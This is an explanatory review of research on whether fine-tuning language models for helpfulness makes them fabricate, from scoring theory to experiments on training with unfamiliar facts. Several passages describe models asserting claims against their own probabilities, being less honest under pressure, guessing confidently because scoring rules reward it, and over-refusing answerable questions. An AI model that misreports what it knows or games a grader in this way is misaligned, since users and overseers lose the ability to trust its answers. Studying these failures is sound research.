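# Does fine-tuning for helpfulness teach language models to fabricate?

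## What fine-tuning does and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as models that only continue text. Their developers then train them further, on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better, so that they respond to questions and follow instructions. This further training is usually called fine-tuning, and it is mainly meant to make the models helpful.

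Assistants also confidently state falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday, a made-up meaning for an acronym, or a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Models fabricate even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could plausibly make this worse, since a model that has learned to always answer will do so even when it doesn't know the answer. The question is therefore whether fine-tuning makes a model state falsehoods that it would not otherwise have stated.

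### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. Developers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it gives high probability to the words that come next in a vast body of web pages, papers and code. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case in unusual detail. Its base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two much shorter rounds on selected text. This took about 47 days for the larger model, and turning it into an assistant took about nine.

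Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the objective of predicting the next token but changes the training text. The model now learns from prompts paired with good responses, which teaches it to follow instructions and format its answers well, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of some 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At this stage, a helpful answer is one that resembles what a careful contractor would write. If the contractor's answer contains a date, training makes the model more likely to produce that date, whether or not the base model had learned it.

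Preference training uses comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula, in which the predicted probability that people prefer an answer scoring a to one scoring b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). That probability is 73% if the first answer scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to increase its answers' scores minus a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

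The reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices, so its score favours true answers only as far as the raters did. Ouyang and colleagues report that they prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. DPO has the same underlying goal as RLHF, so it also trains the model toward whatever the raters liked.

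The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. A rule-based checker replaces the reward model, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses this method because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise could have drowned out the training signal. At this stage, being helpful means only passing the check. In its plain form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know."

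Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Not every developer uses all three. Mellum 2, for example, went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

### Three failures with one name

Researchers call nearly every false output a "hallucination", but they mean different things by it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

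Three failures matter when judging the effects of fine-tuning. In an invented example, a user asks what year the Ostrel footbridge opened. The correct answer is 1928, but the assistant says 1931 without hedging.

This is fabrication if the prompt didn't give the year, the base model could not produce it however anyone asked, and the assistant stated a plausible one as fact. It is factual forgetting if the base model used to answer 1928 and the fine-tuned model no longer does. It is misreporting if the assistant says 1931 even though its own probabilities still favour 1928 or a town record in the prompt gives 1928, perhaps because the user has mentioned hoping for 1931.

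The user sees the same sentence in each case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs the earlier model, the probabilities, or the information the model was given. The cases can also overlap a little. Once a model has forgotten that the correct year is 1928, any year it states is a guess, so forgetting can lead to fabrication.

Studies of fine-tuning differ in which of these they count. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count forgetting. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, and they distinguish it from gaps left by pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues count made-up information in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the input. This is a kind of misreporting, so an improvement there does not show that the model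 invents fewer facts from memory.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures misreporting more directly. It computes the correlation, across many statements, between the probability a model puts on a statement and whether the model then asserts it. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation. It is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its probabilities, so that a false claim is likely to be an honest mistake, and near 1 when the claims and probabilities are almost unrelated. The probability comes from the first token of a multiple-choice answer, which is a rough stand-in for what a model "believes".

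There is decent evidence that inaccuracy and dishonesty are separate failures. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally, then asked again in situations that gave them a reason to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

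The remedies differ too. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sorted three models' wrong answers by whether the model could produce the right answer in a neutral setting. Adding an instruction to be entirely factual corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors when the model could, depending on the model and the set-up, but never more than about 3% when it could not.

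### What to compare an assistant with

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. This version had not been fine-tuned, and its biographies averaged about 14 correct claims and 22 false ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text had none. We therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning caused an assistant's false claims just by counting them.

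One fair test is to compare a model with its own earlier version. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3 because its developers released checkpoints from every training stage. But a base model often needs a few worked questions in its prompt before it answers in a usable form, so some of any difference may come from format. The line between base and fine-tuned models is also less clear than it was, since the Olmo developers deliberately mixed instruction data into the later part of base training. Finally, each stage changes many things at once, which makes it hard to trace a difference to any one of them.

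The other fair test compares two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 8,000 facts the base model had already learned plus 8,000 it had not, and the other on the familiar facts alone. If only the first copy is damaged, the unfamiliar facts are the likely cause. Such experiments isolate a cause well, but their training data is much simpler than anything a developer would use for a product.

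Both tests require deciding what a model knows. Researchers ask the model a question repeatedly, with different example questions in the prompt, and label the fact unfamiliar if the right answer never appears. Kim and colleagues point out that this method can only overstate the model's ignorance, since another rephrasing may produce the right answer but can't undo one already given. In their tests, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

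### How to count errors

Short factual questions are the easiest case. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sorts each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, the error rate is the share answered incorrectly, and the abstention rate is the share not attempted. The benchmark also reports the share of failures that were guesses, which is the number of incorrect replies divided by the total number that were incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

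An invented example shows how far these can differ. Two models get the same 100 questions. Each can reliably answer 40 of them and can only guess at the other 60, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Model A guesses on all 60 and gets 6 right. Model B guesses on only 10 of them, gets 1 right, and answers "I don't know" to the other 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 46 | 41 |
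| Wrong (error rate) | 54 | 9 |
| "I don't know" (abstention rate) | 0 | 50 |
| Share of failures that were guesses | 100% | 15% |
| Share of given answers that were correct | 46% | 82% |

A's accuracy is five points higher than B's, but A also makes six times as many false statements. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, which is the rule behind the main AA-Omniscience score, A scores −8 and B scores +32. However, if B had guessed on the 50 questions it declined to answer, about five of its answers would have been right. Abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly is over-refusal.

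On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. When they told the models that only correct answers earned credit and to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it abstained, and abstention depends heavily on the instructions.

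"Hallucination rate" has more than one definition. Jackson and colleagues use it for the share of failures that were guesses, while *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for wrong answers divided by all questions. Model B would have a hallucination rate of 15% under the first definition and 9% under the second.

Long answers need a different method. FActScore splits a text into individual claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. The base model in the biography test scored 39.1. A model can raise its score by saying less, because an answer with only three safe claims about a person gets a perfect score. The score therefore has to be read alongside coverage, the amount of correct information in the answer. Lin and colleagues report the numbers of correct and false claims next to each model's score, so readers can see whether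 a model scored higher by saying less.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence may be a number given in its answer or a probability read from its output distribution, and the two can differ. Calibration does not measure how often a model is wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

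### The three suspected causes

Each stage after pretraining is suspected of adding falsehoods in its own way. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the suspected cause is training the model to imitate answers that contain facts it doesn't know. This may teach it to answer without a basis, or may overwrite knowledge it already had. If so, an otherwise identical model fine-tuned only on facts it already knew should produce fewer falsehoods.

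Raters and reward models may prefer long, detailed, confident answers to ones that admit a gap in knowledge. If so, preference training would teach the model to produce the first kind regardless of its own probabilities. This hypothesis predicts that reward models will score some confident errors above honest abstentions, and that misreporting will be more common after preference training than before it.

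Right-or-wrong grading could teach a model to fabricate even if raters catch every wrong answer. A guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does, so the model should abstain less as training goes on. Giving some credit for abstaining should reverse that decline.

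## Theoretical reasons to expect training to teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training a model to imitate example answers teaches it to answer whether or not it has the relevant information. Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in 2025 that pretraining already leads models to produce falsehoods, and that common scoring rules then favour models that guess.

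### The imitation argument

In a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts absorbed from its training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model to turn parts of this graph into answers, according to the technology news site The Decoder's account of the lecture. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "sci-fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to report what is in its graph. Now suppose the data also includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", is missing from the graph. Although the answer is true, training on it gives the model practice at naming a film when its graph doesn't contain the answer.

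Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at more length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who write example answers don't know which facts the base model has learned.
2. Some of their answers will therefore contain facts it hasn't learned.
3. Training makes the model more likely to give those answers anyway.
4. The model can do this by memorizing each answer, or by learning a general habit of producing something plausible.
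5. Developers want fine-tuning to generalize beyond the examples. If it does so here, the model learns to make things up.

The argument applies only to questions that the model has to answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarizing a supplied text, where the facts are in the prompt, or to writing a story, where the user wants the model to make things up.

Conversely, if the examples say "I don't know" where the model does know, the model learns to withhold answers. Goldberg expected both problems when developers train a small model to copy ChatGPT's answers, a cheap and popular method at the time. The small model would learn to make up answers where ChatGPT knew more than it did, and to decline where it knew something ChatGPT didn't. Schulman likewise predicted that models made this way, such as Alpaca, would hallucinate more.

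Step 4 is an empirical matter, although Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds". The reasoning doesn't establish how often a model will learn the general habit instead of memorizing the answer. The argument also assumes that the model has some internal sign of whether it knows a fact. Without one, the model couldn't distinguish familiar examples from unfamiliar ones, so training couldn't teach it to heed or ignore the difference. Schulman thought that models do have such a sign, at least for simple questions.

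One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that Schulman's account treats the knowledge graph as fixed, whereas fine-tuning usually changes all of the model's parameters. Training on "Solo" might therefore add the fact, as pretraining would. Another commenter answered that this helps only with the facts in the data. A model that learns the populations of a few countries during fine-tuning still doesn't know the populations of the others, but it has practiced stating such numbers. This reply seems right, though it means the size of the effect depends on how the model absorbs new facts, which only experiments can settle.

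A third reader cited the InstructGPT results, in which models fabricated less after supervised fine-tuning than either the base models or the models after RLHF. Someone else replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. A better answer is that those results come from tasks such as summarizing, which Goldberg had excluded from the argument.

### Schulman's remedy and its conditions

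Schulman thought reinforcement learning could fix the problem. With this method, the model learns from scores on its own answers, so nobody has to work out in advance what it knows. As Goldberg explains, made-up answers are usually wrong, so in the long run they get low scores and the model learns to rely on its knowledge or abstain.

According to Schulman, reinforcement learning can teach a model when to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but only if the fine-tuning data first includes examples of an assistant doing these things. Goldberg explains that the order matters because a model that never writes "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it.

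The reward also has to track correctness, and Schulman doubted that OpenAI's reward tracked it well enough. The company's reward model gave little information about how much more correct one answer was than another. Labellers sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, so training favoured "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers were harder to judge because most mix true and false statements.

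Goldberg sketched a suitable reward, with a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer. He warned that this reward would be hard to get right, since the model might learn to say "I don't know" too often. His optimism about reinforcement learning therefore depends on a wrong answer scoring worse than an abstention, whereas under a right-or-wrong reward both score 0.

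### Why pretraining already produces falsehoods

The imitation argument concerns what fine-tuning adds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that became the 2026 *Nature* paper, starts with pretraining. It proves that a well-trained base model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

The proof connects writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements and errors in equal parts. The valid ones come from the same source as the training text, and the errors are random picks from all the plausible errors. A classifier has to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as this classifier: it accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above a cut-off, and otherwise rejects it. The cut-off is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The theorem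 is then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model writes an error. V is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often the source of the training text does.

The classifier can misclassify in two ways, and each implies that the model writes errors. If the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/E. The same error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

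Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. A model with δ = 0 must then also put 30% of its output on statements below the cut-off. Each valid statement below the cut-off can take up at most 1/E of the output, so together they take up at most V/E. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday but must answer with a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

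A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model abstains far more often than abstentions appear in its training text, which makes δ large and the bound uninformative. Pretraining tends to keep δ close to zero. If δ were larger, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

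### Facts that appear only once

The second theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. It uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample occur exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about 20%. A model can only guess at facts it has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Base models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

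The exact bound subtracts several corrections from that share. One is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples of this kind. If the share is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely support the relation between one-off facts, calibration and errors.

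Adding honest abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that nearly attains the bound. It memorizes every fact in its training data. On unseen questions, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the source text and otherwise picks an answer at random. That rate matches how often people abstain, which reflects gaps in their knowledge rather than in the model's.

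The theorem doesn't explain every kind of fabrication. Invented references are among the best-known failures, even though websites and reference lists mention most published articles several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such details poorly. This is a different cause, which their first theorem also covers.

Fine-tuning can break the link between calibration and error because it doesn't train the model only to match its source text. The preprint therefore limits its result to base models, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Its example of a system that doesn't hallucinate is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

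In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, says that later training reduces hallucination and could in principle eliminate it. Under the theorem, a base model can eliminate otherwise unavoidable errors only by becoming less calibrated in this sense, so worse calibration after fine-tuning is not by itself a sign of more fabrication.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

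Later training might be able to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because of how answers are scored. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an abstention earns none. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so giving that answer scores better on average than saying "I don't know". This holds however little the model knows, and even if it can search the web, because some searches fail.

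A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the guessing threshold, t. For a model that is 40% sure of its best answer, the choice comes out as follows.

| Penalty L | Guessing threshold t | Average score for answering | Better choice |
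|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Abstain |

For this model, any penalty above two-thirds of a point for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice. Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer sets the same threshold. Goldberg's reward both penalizes wrong answers and gives credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.2 and a wrong answer −1, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being correct is above (0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 60%.

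Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention. The benchmarks came from four leaderboards as of June 2025 and included the software test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help gets 3 or 4, and a fair one that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so it too could score a plausible fabrication higher than an honest "I don't know".

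Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some prominent tests, such as AA-Omniscience, do penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues also cite a similar "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

The claim that benchmarks influence how models behave is less certain than the arithmetic showing that benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, so the scoring rule influences the resulting model even if nobody trains on the benchmark. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the influence is. A developer who also wants to limit false statements can accept a slightly lower score. The incentive is much more direct in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, where the same scoring rule determines each update to the model.

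Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model would answer when unsure, but it doesn't fully explain why the model would sound certain. The proof compares answers with abstentions. If a grader gives full credit to "probably 1931, but I'm not sure", the model loses nothing by adding the caveat. Explaining the confident tone also requires graders who mark down hedging or raters who dislike it.

### The open-rubric trial

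Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark instructions state how wrong answers and abstentions are scored, as the instructions for some school exams do. They call this an open rubric. In the preprint, they call the behaviour they want "behavioral calibration", which means answering when the probability of being right is above the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise.

To see what such rubrics would reward, they tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

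Each cell in the table below gives the figure for ordinary answers, then the figure with the consistency check. Each share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the published net score.

| | Correct, no rubric stated | Wrong, no rubric stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
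| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rubric, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's ordinary answers scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the penalty, and would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty when the prompt didn't state it.

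The check also came out ahead, by one or two points, when the rubric set no penalty for wrong answers, but the method was different. Because this rubric ruled out abstaining, the researchers had the models pick the better of their two answers. The result shows that a second attempt helps accuracy a little, not that models can abstain and still score high on accuracy.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four got negative scores for their ordinary answers, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

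This is good evidence of overconfidence, but the trial can't identify its cause, because all four models had already been fine-tuned and the researchers changed only the prompts. The models may have learned to answer too readily, or they may be poor at estimating their own chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, which limits the method's practical use. *I-CALM* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, has the same limit because it leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, along with short reminders to be truthful and humble.

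### Objections and what the theory leaves open

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can only continue text. In their view, it has no mechanism for withholding an answer and no representation of the gaps in its knowledge, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the cause of its falsehoods. Their evidence is the Licensing Oracle, a separate program they built that checks each answer against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

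OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation of text. Ackermann and Emanuilov respond that the model would only be repeating a learned pattern, without knowing when it applies.

The disagreement depends on whether anything inside the model tracks its chance of being right. The preprint cites work finding such signals in models' activations and in their answers about their own knowledge. If the signals exist, learning to abstain could be useful even if the model has no deeper grasp of truth. The Licensing Oracle shows that an outside check works but doesn't test whether a different reward would, so it doesn't answer this question. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, since Kalai and colleagues place the origin of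 the errors in pretraining and not in incentives.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) proves that for certain formally defined sets of questions, a system that abstains to avoid ever stating a falsehood may have to give up many of the answers it could otherwise provide. The result concerns what is computable in principle and does not estimate how many answers real models would have to give up.

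*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the scoring argument from benchmarks to training. It argues that reinforcement learning on final outcomes selects against partial answers and honest failures, and that the resulting habit carries over to questions the model should decline to answer. It states that a fix that cured three separate failures of reasoning models at once, without involving abstention, would refute this claim. That condition is hard to meet, since a fix that cured only two of them would not refute it.

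This theoretical work includes no measurements from a fine-tuning run. Vempala calls the work on the theorems "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues grant that RLHF and similar methods have reduced hallucinations, but add in the preprint that current practice may make some of them worse. They don't estimate the net effect. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues identify both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two empirically. Naboulsi writes that researchers would have to change the reward during training to prove that it causes fabrication.

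## Experiments that fine-tune on facts the model does not know

Two studies tested the imitation argument by changing only the fine-tuning data. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on varying amounts of unfamiliar facts and measured how well it still answered questions it could answer before fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed the training answers to unfamiliar questions and recorded how the model responded to other questions it couldn't answer.

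### How SliCK grades a model's knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues took their facts from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from the Wikidata database. Each is about a single fact concerning a person, place or thing, such as where someone was born. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google.

Their grading method is SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. The model receives each question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved questions of the same type. Each time, it gives one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. The grade depends on how often these answers are correct.

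| Grade | Greedy answers | Random draws | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
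| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so the method can count a correct paraphrase as an error. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong. The Unknown grade also appears largely accurate, since no fine-tuned copy got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right in the runs that trained on a single grade or on the natural mix of grades.

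### Unfamiliar facts and lost accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of Unknown facts from none to all while keeping the mix of question types the same. They trained a copy of the model on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it had memorized every answer. They also used early stopping, a common way to avoid training for too long, by saving the version from each run that did best on separate development questions, usually after five to ten epochs.

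The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so memorizing the training facts couldn't help. A copy that scored lower than another was therefore making worse use of what the base model had already learned.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (the first three grades together). At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the Known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy on the development questions then declined as it memorized more of the Unknown facts. Training sets with more Unknown facts led to lower test accuracy, and the difference grew with longer training.

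A set with more Unknown facts also has fewer Known ones, which might have explained the lower scores. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left. With early stopping, deleting them made almost no difference. But after 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets did clearly worse than those trained on the reduced sets. So the Unknown facts were harmful, but mainly once the model had learned them.

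A regression across all the sets and epochs puts a size on this:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known facts learned) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned)

Accuracy is in percent, and both quantities in brackets are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set. The equation fits closely (R² = 0.86). For a set that is half Unknown, it implies that learning all the Unknown facts lowers accuracy by about four points. The accuracy of the copy trained on that mix fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The regression shows only a correlation, so the deletion test is better evidence that the Unknown facts caused the loss.

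Accuracy also fell on question types absent from the fine-tuning data, such as who founded an organization or who wrote a book. On seven such types, the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0, and the drop was at most 6 points, compared with 14 for the types in the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues then trained separate copies of the model, each on facts of a single grade. Each cell below gives test accuracy at early stopping, then after 50 epochs.

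| Grade of the training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |

After long training, the copy fine-tuned only on Unknown facts lost almost a third of its overall accuracy. It also got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model's greedy answers to these had always been right. Fine-tuning on WeaklyKnown facts caused similar but milder damage, so the harm isn't limited to facts the model has never produced.

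Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knew best. It raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions by about ten points more, with almost no loss of accuracy on the remaining questions. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at using facts it has only partly learned, depending on the examples. A developer who trained only on HighlyKnown facts would miss some of that benefit.

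In a last experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown questions in the half-Unknown set with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, whereas the copy trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The new labels removed three-fifths of the false answers but also some correct ones. They prevented most of the later damage, and after 50 epochs the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered.

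### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues begin with what a model can learn from an example when it doesn't know the answer. It could memorize the answer, but that is hard if nothing in its earlier training connects the answer to the question. It can reduce its training error more easily by learning a response that works fairly well for unfamiliar questions in general. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

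P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. For each example i, sᵢ is the training signal, either a target answer or a reward, and L is the loss, which training reduces. The questions don't appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for all of them. The hypothesis is that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and defaults to it when later asked an unfamiliar question.

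In supervised fine-tuning, a model that cannot tell which answer is correct minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those examples have the answer B and half have C, a model that gives B and C a probability of 50% each has an average loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D gives a loss of 1.39.

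Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while in the second's, half were B and half were C. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

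The experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, bears more directly on fabrication. It compared three copies:

- The first learned the true answer to every training question. On unfamiliar test questions, it increasingly gave wrong answers.
- The second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and true answers for the rest. It increasingly said "I don't know" as the test questions became less familiar.
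- The third learned "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The second copy behaved differently from the third, which was trained on random labels, so practice at saying "I don't know" is not enough. The labels have to match what the model knows. The second copy also applied the distinction to questions it hadn't trained on, which it could do only if something inside the model varied with how familiar a question was. At least for short trivia questions, this result supports Schulman's assumption that such a signal exists, which Ackermann and Emanuilov deny.

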